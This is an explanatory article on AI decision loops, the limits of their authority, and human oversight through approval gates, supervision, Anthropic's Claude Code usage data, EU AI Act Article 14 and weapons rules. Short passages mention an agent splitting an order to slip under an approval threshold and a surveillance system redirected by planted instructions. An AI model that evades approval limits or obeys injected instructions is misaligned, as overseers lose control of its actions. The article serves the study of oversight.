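# AI decision loops with bounded authority under human oversight

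## What a decision loop is and how its authority can be bounded

A decision loop is a system that repeatedly takes in data, chooses an action, carries it out and adjusts to the result. Thermostats, trading programs and the AI agents that companies now connect to their ordering and maintenance systems all work this way. Whoever runs a loop gives it some decision authority, which is the set of decisions it may make without asking anyone. The loop's authority limits are the boundaries of that set. Human oversight is what people do to keep the loop within its limits and to correct it when the limits turn out to be wrong.

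### One turn of the loop

A household thermostat measures the room temperature (sense), compares it with the temperature the householder chose (decide), switches the boiler on or off (act) and then measures the temperature again. This feedback makes the effect of each action an input to the next decision, so the thermostat can correct its errors without any information about the weather or the walls. A plain thermostat does not learn and always applies the same rule. A thermostat with the fourth stage (learn) changes its own rule, for example by recording how long the house takes to warm up and starting the boiler earlier as a result.

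For example, an AI agent (a language model with access to outside software) might restock a warehouse. It reads stock counts, recent sales and delivery times. It predicts that printer paper will run out in nine days, decides to order 400 boxes from the cheaper of two suppliers, and sends the order. When sales come in below the forecast, it lowers its estimate for the following month. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of replenishment among the jobs that supply-chain agents carry out within predefined boundaries. Some descriptions use fewer stages. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has three (gather context, take action, observe outcome) and treats deciding as part of acting. For oversight, it is better to keep the two separate, because the time between them is the last chance for anyone to stop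 an order before it has an effect.

The oldest of the idea's several origins is feedback control, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener made the centre of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, also described the learning stage. Between games, a checkers program of the time reweighed the factors in its strategy according to which games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

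The American military strategist John Boyd described decision-making against an opponent as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually shortened to OODA. In his account, a fighter who moves through the cycle faster can leave an adversary confused. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s but did not need a sketch of the loop until the early 1990s. Many readers have concluded that the shorter loop always wins, which INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) calls an over-simplification. Still, a loop in a contest has a rival and a reason to hurry, unlike a thermostat.

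IBM developed its version out of a more practical concern that computer systems were becoming too complicated for their administrators. Its *Autonomic Computing* (2004) describes an "autonomic manager" that monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. *Foundations of Autonomic Computing* explains that the manager acts whenever the system's state differs from the desired state. The manager works like a thermostat for servers, with people supplying the objectives.

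### Capability, autonomy and authority

A loop's capability is what it can do, its autonomy is how independently it works, and its decision authority is what it is allowed to decide. The restocking agent might be capable of negotiating a new supply contract and might run all night with nobody watching, but have authority only to reorder products already on a list.

Discussions of AI agents often confuse capability, permission and autonomy. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls confusing capability with permission a category error: a robot's ability to run a warehouse by itself does not authorise it to work as independently in a care home. Autonomy is also a matter of choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", so a developer can lower it without making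 the agent less capable.

A single system's capability, autonomy and authority can differ widely. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, gives the example of Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns from the 1970s that defend warships against incoming threats and use no AI. Once a person activates one, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within ranges that operators have set, even if the target is friendly. Such a gun has little capability by present standards and a great deal of autonomy, and its authority is narrow in scope but lethal. Schraagen concludes that machines only ever have bounded autonomy, since people activate them and choose the parameters.

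*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grades each agent at the oil company ExxonMobil twice, once for what it can do and once for how much independence the company allows it. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could plan and finish the whole job from a single instruction, but a person approves the consequential repairs because unsupervised repairs can corrupt other systems that use the data. Another agent assists engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The two cases show that a firm can give an agent less independence than it is capable of, but the company provides no error rates for comparison, so it is unclear what the firm loses by doing so.

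Researchers disagree somewhat about how far an agent's capability should limit its autonomy. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on the autonomy a company may allow. Trumpler and colleagues call autonomy "orthogonal to capability", based on a simulated beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which the firms in a supply chain order from one another. More autonomy helped the firms upstream and harmed those downstream, with only a weak overall link to cost. One simulated game is weak evidence for such a general claim. On either view, a high score on a capability test is not enough to decide how much an agent may do alone.

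Access is also easily confused with authority. An agent that holds the password to a supplier's website can place any order the website accepts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) therefore distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which applies when the system acts. The difference matters less with human staff, because an employee with the same password may hold back from an odd-looking order out of professional judgment or fear of dismissal. As *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) points out, organisations cannot assume that software will restrain itself in this way, so they have to write into the grant of authority much that used to go unsaid.

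*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves the word "autonomous" for systems over which nobody keeps the authority to revoke or override. By this definition, a self-driving car whose owner picks the destination and can interrupt the trip is delegated, not autonomous. The same is true of every decision loop under human oversight, even if people rarely check it.

### The dimensions of authority

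A grant of authority has several dimensions, and it can be tight on one and wide open on another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each grant name the resource, the operation, the bounds on values, an expiry date, any approval the agent needs, and whether the agent may pass the permission on. If it may, a second agent should never receive more than the first one held. With invented figures, the warehouse's grant to its restocking agent might look like this:

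| Dimension | Limit on the restocking agent |
|---|---|
| Kind of action | Reorders listed products from approved suppliers; signs no new contracts |
| Size | No single order above €5,000 |
| Total budget | No more than €40,000 in a week |
| Duration | The grant ends after 90 days unless the purchasing manager renews it |
| Reversibility | Only orders that the warehouse can cancel within 24 hours |
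| Lapse conditions | No orders while stock counts are over an hour old, or while sales run at more than twice the forecast |

A limit on the size of each action does not cap a loop's total spending, because the loop repeats. An agent that placed one €5,000 order every minute could stay within its size limit and still spend €300,000 in an hour. In 1960, Wiener described a similar case in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable stock, although no single bottle is a mistake.

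Reversibility depends on the setting and on timing. Zheng and colleagues classify a coding agent's changes to a software repository as reversible, since the earlier version remains, and an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. The right to cancel an order within 24 hours helps only if somebody notices the bad order in that time.

Lapse conditions cover changes in the world that occur while the loop itself stays the same. Shajari describes a trading agent whose owners tested it under assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions, even though the agent's model, strategy and credentials have not changed. Its authority should then shrink, perhaps to smaller positions, to trades that a person approves, or to recommendations only. An order that the agent had authority to place may still be queued when that authority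 shrinks, so its authority must be checked again just before the order takes effect.

An agent should pass a decision that falls outside its limits to a person or body with more authority, a step known as escalation. The restocking agent should escalate a €9,000 paper order even if it is right that the warehouse needs the paper.

Because authority has several dimensions, it cannot be ranked on a single scale. If the purchasing manager raises the cap on orders to €8,000 and removes half the suppliers from the list, the agent's authority grows in one dimension and shrinks in another. Most of the established terms for human oversight, however, describe levels on a single scale.

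### Labels for the human role

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) defines four common labels for human oversight of AI in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. With a human in the loop, the system stops at an approval gate and waits for a person to say yes or no. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or override it. With the human out of the loop, it runs without routine intervention, within safety constraints and with fallbacks. With a human in command, a person sets the goals, limits and thresholds for escalation, and the system works within them.

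Sharma and Pursiainen regard the difference between "in" and "on" the loop as the crucial one. The difference is what happens to the restocking agent's order when the person does nothing. The order is blocked if the person is in the loop but goes through if they are on it.

Unlike the other three labels, "in command" describes what people do before the loop runs, so any of the three can still apply while it is running. At the highest level of autonomy permitted in the ExxonMobil scheme, people write the policies and then leave the agent to act within them. Zheng and colleagues nickname that level "mind off". Much the same arrangement can therefore be called "in command", which suggests full human control, or "mind off", which suggests none.

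Advice on which role suits which decision is also inconsistent. Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, considers the out-of-the-loop approach best for quick, standardised, frequent decisions where an error does little harm. Sharma and Pursiainen would also use it to stop cascading electrical failures, where an error could do great harm, because people are physically too slow to act. The two papers disagree about decisions that are both fast and consequential, which are the hard cases for oversight generally. Both papers are conceptual, and neither includes a test of its advice.

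Older scales of automation underlie these labels. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, defines ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which is an approval gate. At level 7, it acts on its own and always informs the person afterward.

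A single level for a whole system proved too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action) and allowed each its own level. An aircraft's ground proximity warning automates the first two and leaves the pilot to pull up. Its successor, automatic ground collision avoidance, takes control if the pilot does not pull up. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) places it at level 7. The four functions correspond roughly to sensing, deciding and acting. None of them covers learning, so the model has no level for a system that rewrites its own rule.

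In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. For example, a restocking agent could place every order itself, under limits that the manager can read and change at any time. The manager has real control only if they find out in time when the limits need changing.

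### Speed and the problem of oversight

People delegate decisions to loops largely because loops are fast, but that speed also makes them hard to oversee. Wiener warned in 1960 that because humans are slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". A person with a stop button still needs the information that would justify pressing it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal comes back about where the limbs are.

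Machine speed is a pace at which actions take effect before a person could understand them and step in. It need not mean milliseconds, since the owner of the bottle factory learned of the trouble six months too late.

There are four main views on how people should exercise judgment under these conditions. The first is that they should approve each consequential decision. The second is that they should supervise the loop and be able to interrupt it. The third is that they should set limits in advance, which are then enforced automatically. The fourth is that a second AI should review each action and be able to block it, with human judgment behind it. Supporters of these views disagree about whether people catch errors in time, how the harm from delay compares with the benefit of review, whether preset limits hold in practice, what happens to those limits when loops learn and interact, and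 who is responsible for a decision that no person made.

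## The view that a person must decide every consequential action

Under the strictest of the four views, a loop may prepare a consequential action but must then stop at an approval gate, where a person decides whether the action goes ahead. Supporters accept that this makes loops slower. If a loop runs too fast for a person to make these decisions, they would slow it down or not build it.

### Why a person should decide

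The argument starts from irreversible harms. Feedback helps a loop only if the first bad result can be corrected. A warehouse that orders too much paper can return it, but after a fatal air strike or the leak of a medical record, a better decision next time does not help the person already harmed. For such actions, a check is useful only if it comes before the action.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, illustrates this with a nuclear false alarm. By their account, in 1980 warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, though the news report they cite is about an alarm in 1979. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared one warning system with another. The episode is good evidence for keeping a human decision before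 a launch, but it also shows that the decision depended on a second source of information. An approver who saw only the faulty system's output would have had no way to catch the error.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly oppose fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They rank systems on five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the AI model has no influence on what the program does next. At the fourth, it chooses which functions to use, when and how, but people decide which functions exist. At the fifth, it writes new ones. They then consider how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Autonomy reduces safety because steps that look harmless can combine into a harmful sequence, and because guardrails cover only what people foresaw, while the agent can keep creating processes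 outside them. Misplaced trust adds to the risk, since people are more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper does not measure them. Its sources are research literature, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and it does not estimate how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. It also says that higher autonomy makes agents more helpful, which is in tension with its conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". Some researchers want full autonomy, either to study human intelligence or as part of artificial general intelligence, which they hope could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

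Another argument would hold even if machines made fewer errors than people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and must bear the moral weight of each death. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots without fear or anger might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If Arkin is right, anyone who wants to minimise wrongful deaths has a strong reason to use them. But Heyns's objection is about respect for the person killed, so casualty figures cannot settle the disagreement. The same issue arises in less serious decisions. Someone who is refused a loan may want to explain to a person that the missed payments date from a stay in hospital.

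Supporters can point out that speed is often a design choice. The restocking agent can place an order in a second, but the warehouse loses nothing if the order waits until the purchasing manager is back from lunch. A loop like this is too fast for human decisions only because someone built it without a pause. The argument is much weaker when an opponent or the laws of physics determine how fast the system must act, as with shipboard guns that fire at incoming missiles. Requiring approval for each shot would give up the defence, so supporters have to accept that loss or allow an exception.

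### How an approval gate works

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a gate in which a policy engine, a program separate from the AI model, checks what an agent is doing at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. The engine can allow or deny an action, modify it, or defer it until some condition holds. It can also pause the agent, narrow its permissions, roll back what it has already done, or escalate.

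To escalate, the engine takes the agent's current state, some context for the decision and the identity of a higher authority. It registers the request as pending, notifies that authority and suspends the agent until a reply arrives.

Comparing the price of the restocking agent's €9,000 paper order with the €5,000 limit is enough to trigger the gate. Tallam's own example, a plan whose risk exceeds a threshold defined for the person who delegated the task, is less clear-cut. The engine could stop the paper order as soon as it appears in the agent's plan or just before it goes to the supplier. Stopping it early avoids wasted work, but the details may still change after the manager approves. Just before the order goes out, the details are final, but the engine has less information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

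A suspended agent must be able to resume where it stopped. At the planning stage, the engine saves the plan, the inputs used to make it and the chain of delegation that gave the agent its authority. Just before the action, the engine saves the finished order, a checkpoint to return to and an idempotency token, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. Without the token, an agent that resumed after an interruption might order the paper twice.

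Tallam mentions a summary of the plan but says little else about what the approver sees. For the paper order, the manager would need at least the supplier, the price, the limit that the order exceeds, the stock count and how old that count is. If the agent writes the summary, the manager is judging the agent's own account, in which a wrong stock count looks as convincing as a right one. If the engine takes the count directly from the warehouse's records, the manager can at least check the agent's account against them.

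In Tallam's design, the manager can reply with any of the six interventions, not just accept or reject. For example, the manager could cut the order to 200 boxes or let the agent continue with narrower permissions. The reply can also come from an agent with more authority or an automated workflow, so a company could install the whole mechanism without any person deciding anything. To satisfy the strict view, the company would also need a rule that only people may answer certain requests.

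Sometimes nobody answers a request for approval. Tallam gives pausing an optional time limit, after which the agent resumes, and gives deferral a deadline, after which the engine decides again. Escalation has neither, so the agent waits until someone answers. If silence counted as consent, the gate would become supervision. But the warehouse will eventually run out of paper if the agent keeps waiting. The company can shorten the wait by passing an unanswered request to a deputy after, say, four hours. By the time a late approval arrives, prices and stock may have changed. The agent's authority may also have lapsed, since every delegation in Tallam's design has an expiry time.

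For the most serious actions, one approver may not be enough. Banks often require two people to release a large payment, and armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. In software, the engine would suspend the action until two different people had approved it, neither of whom had made the request. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The confirmations must be separate because a second approver who already knows the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

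Tallam's test implementation of the policy engine took under ten microseconds to decide on each request, so nearly all the delay at a gate comes from waiting for the person. The tests involved no live agent or human approvers, so they did not measure how many bad requests an approver would catch.

### How far the law requires a human decision

None of the rules closest to this view adopts it in full. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under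 the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. This safeguard works as an appeal, because a human steps in only on request and after the decision has been made.

Because the rule applies only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

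The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores to predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to applicants, and the bank could not have explained it.

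Under the judgment, a person's presence at the last step does not prove that a person made the decision. The court set no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so a lender that weighs the score against plenty of other evidence may fall outside it. In February 2025, the court built on the judgment in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, holding that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce such a score. By contrast, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would allow an organisation to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

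The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that does not oblige anyone to approve each strike. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, senior officials must instead review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it qualifies for an exemption. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too sudden or too numerous for a person to handle. The officials approve the loop as a whole, and it can then make many decisions on its own. The people who use it remain bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement, as Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive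 also does not rule out weapons that are too fast for human decisions, as the strict view would. When it came out, Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive's January 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warned that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

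International rules are at an earlier stage. On November 21, 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of government experts to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Beatrice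 Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it postponed the problem for two more years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Even this demand would not require a person to approve every strike. The Red Cross's 2021 position would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others, within limits on their targets, area and time of operation, as long as people supervised them and could switch them off.

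### Reserving approval for the actions that matter

A busy agent may take thousands of steps a day. A person who had to approve each one would stall the agent or, through approval fatigue, stop reading the requests. Supporters of human decision reply that only a few actions need approval. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, and they do not ask for a person to approve everything. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, reserve human authority for "critical decisions". They also accept supervision or the power to override in place of human validation, which makes their rule looser than the strict view. Tallam's design requires explicit authorisation for irreversible actions.

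This reply makes the view workable, but someone or something must now sort the actions first, and the approver can't stop a harmful action that the sorting fails to send to the gate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions, the sorting sends 80 of them to the gate, and the approver catches 90% of those. The gate stops 72, and even a perfect approver would stop only 80.

One method is to sort actions by kind. Tallam has policy writers classify each kind beforehand as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible. This works well for missile launches, which are rare and easy to recognise, but less well for email. Nobody can unsend an email, so under a strict reading an agent that answers 200 customers a day would need 200 approvals, most of them for trivial messages. A threshold on size, by contrast, can let through actions that should have been reviewed. If every order above €5,000 needs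 approval, an agent that learns that smaller orders go through faster may split its €9,000 paper order in two, without any intention to deceive. Tallam recognises the general problem that a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised, and would have the engine take account of the agent's earlier actions in the session. Policy writers would still have to anticipate which combinations are dangerous.

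Sorting actions by kind also requires a list of what the agent can do. If an agent can't write and run its own code, developers know which functions exist and can mark the dangerous ones for approval. Agents that write and run their own code can create actions that aren't on the list, which gives Mitchell and colleagues a good reason to draw their line at such agents.

The system can also select the cases that need human review. Kang and colleagues require it to recognise the limits of its knowledge and flag uncertain or high-risk cases. This misses cases in which the system is confident and wrong, where human judgment would be most valuable. The missile warning was an error of this kind, since the computers reported an attack and people doubted the report.

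The SCHUFA judgment also applies to sorting, because the step that settles the outcome can come before the step a person approves. If the restocking agent discards eleven of twelve possible suppliers and asks the manager to approve an order from the twelfth, the manager can refuse the order but had no say in choosing the supplier.

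## The view that a person should supervise and be able to intervene

Supporters of supervision would let the restocking agent place orders by itself while the manager monitors its work as a whole, including how it chooses suppliers, and steps in when something looks wrong. They argue that people contribute more this way than by approving or rejecting each step.

### Why people would watch the whole

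Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, sometimes asks users to approve a single command and sometimes a plan for a whole task. Users are far more likely to reject a plan than a command. They approve 97% of the permission requests for commands but reject 39% of the plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that people judge plans better, because most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be correct, and a developer can reject a plan as a matter of taste.

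They also keep more of the planning for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Requiring approval for every action would therefore make people rule on the kind of decision they have mostly left to the agent.

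Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Supporters of supervision can take this as a sign that approval requests get little attention. But it also shows a weakness in reviewing only results, since a developer who inspects only the finished code will not see if the agent read a file of passwords while producing it.

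The theory behind supervision predates AI agents. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, divided the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. An intervention leads back to new instructions, and the lessons of one run shape the next plan. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and asked them to draw their own workflows. The revised scheme has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable). Some developers cope with the load by putting most of their effort into planning. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise describes oversight that begins when developers configure the agent.

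### The parts of a supervised loop

A supervisor needs a display of what the loop has done and what it is set to do next. For the restocking agent, that means current stock counts, the week's orders and spending, and the orders planned for tomorrow. If the display leaves out tomorrow's orders, the manager can react only after the money is committed.

A complete log is a poor way to show people what an agent is doing. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting the work of coding agents, users typically started from an overview, found the part that concerned them and opened the details there instead of following the whole record. Better displays also have limits. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for supervising several coding agents at once in a controlled study with 16 participants. People finished more tasks and spent less effort keeping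 track, but their control over the agents did not improve. They knew when an agent needed them but not always how to redirect it, and some felt less familiar with the code.

People do not watch all the time, so the loop also needs alarms. People learn to ignore an alarm that is too sensitive, while one that is not sensitive enough misses errors. Neither helps if the system is confidently wrong. Scheduled check-ins avoid this problem because they happen whether or not the system has detected anything. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and only two wanted to hear from the agent solely when something risky or unexpected occurred.

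The supervisor must also be able to pause the loop or stop it altogether. Neither recalls an order already sent. A stop also needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm. An aircraft, for example, can't switch off in mid-air. The warehouse can go a day without orders but not a month, so its safe state might be a fixed weekly order that needs no AI.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that show what stopping an AI system can involve. In the first, engineers extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without first repeating their controlled tests. During a test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill-switch fail-safe. In the second, an internal test of a defence surveillance system, planted instructions made the system "talk about puppies instead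 of ships". The only remedy its architect could offer was a full reset that erased everything the system had learned. A supervisor who knows that intervening could mean such a loss has a reason to hesitate.

The last part is a window in which somebody can undo an action. It is long enough only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < length of the window.

Suppose the supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours and the manager looks at the orders every morning at nine. If an order is placed at 9:05, the manager first sees it the next morning, with five minutes left to cancel it. A second check at nine in the evening would give the manager at least 12 hours to cancel any order.

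### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much independence people give agents. The data came from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of outside software) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The company could not link these calls into sessions, so it analysed each one separately. To protect privacy, Claude classified the material and researchers did not read it.

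New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

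Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may just have taken time to change the setting, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

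Most interruptions were not made to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. The study does not count the harmful actions that interruptions prevented, so it documents how people supervise but not how well supervision works.

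Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding sessions that developers chose to make public, Claude Code asked for clarification less often (about 3% of turns) than users interrupted it (3.5% to 5.2%). Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but it would be unwise to rely on agents to ask at the right moment.

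Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Some of these may have been tests, since Anthropic could not distinguish real use from evaluations. The data cover a single provider over a few months, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the work before releasing it. Anthropic expects the move to supervision to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

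Based on these findings, Anthropic argues against laws that require a person to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent and gains when customers use it with less friction, so it has a commercial interest in this position. Its argument also does not refute the more moderate case for approval gates, because few supporters of human decision-making want a gate at every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

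Newer figures show a further decline in the use of approvals. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. On August 14, the company replaced user approval of each action with an automated reviewer as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users on these plans now have to choose to keep approvals, whereas the people in the February study had to choose to give them up.

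### What practitioners expect

Other industries have moved less. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, cars, banking and government. Nearly all kept a human in the loop by default. Many expected to move to a human on the loop, but few had done so.

The consultant who described the runaway underwater vehicle wanted people in the loop at the start and would then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The vehicle's failure shows that this approach depends on testing, since its engineers had granted more autonomy without the tests that would have justified it. Some organisations cannot release the human at all. One bank, for example, requires a human in the loop for every AI system. The defence architect said that national law, more than technology, kept people involved in lethal decisions,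 and expected the law to change quickly in a war.

The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and by referral, and did not aim for a representative sample. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced engineers expect but weak evidence that the change would be safe, especially since one participant, an architect of driver-assistance systems, said that methods for assuring such systems lag several steps behind their deployment.

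### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is close to a legal specification for a supervised loop. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring but probably not an agent that orders paper. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text, lists what those people must be able to do. One example of a high-risk system is one that screens job applicants and rejects the weakest.

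The recruiter in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, such as poor performance on applicants with career breaks. They must also be able to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, such as a doubling of rejections since Monday, and interpret its output correctly, which includes knowing whether a score of 62 is a probability or a rank.

The provider must also enable the recruiter to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This is a modest requirement, since attention fades during long periods of monitoring. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can display a warning, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter must check each day.

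The recruiter must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, for example by reinstating a rejected applicant. They must also be able to intervene or press a stop button that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Here, a safe state would leave the remaining applications in the queue rather than reject them.

These abilities suit supervision, but a company could also provide them through an approval gate. The law requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not prescribe a particular role for the person, except in the two-person check on biometric matches. Article 14 also sets no time limit for a stop to take effect, though a regulator could argue that a stop button that always works too late is not effective oversight.

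No provider has to comply yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments, in force since July 27, did not change the wording of Article 14, as the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

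| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
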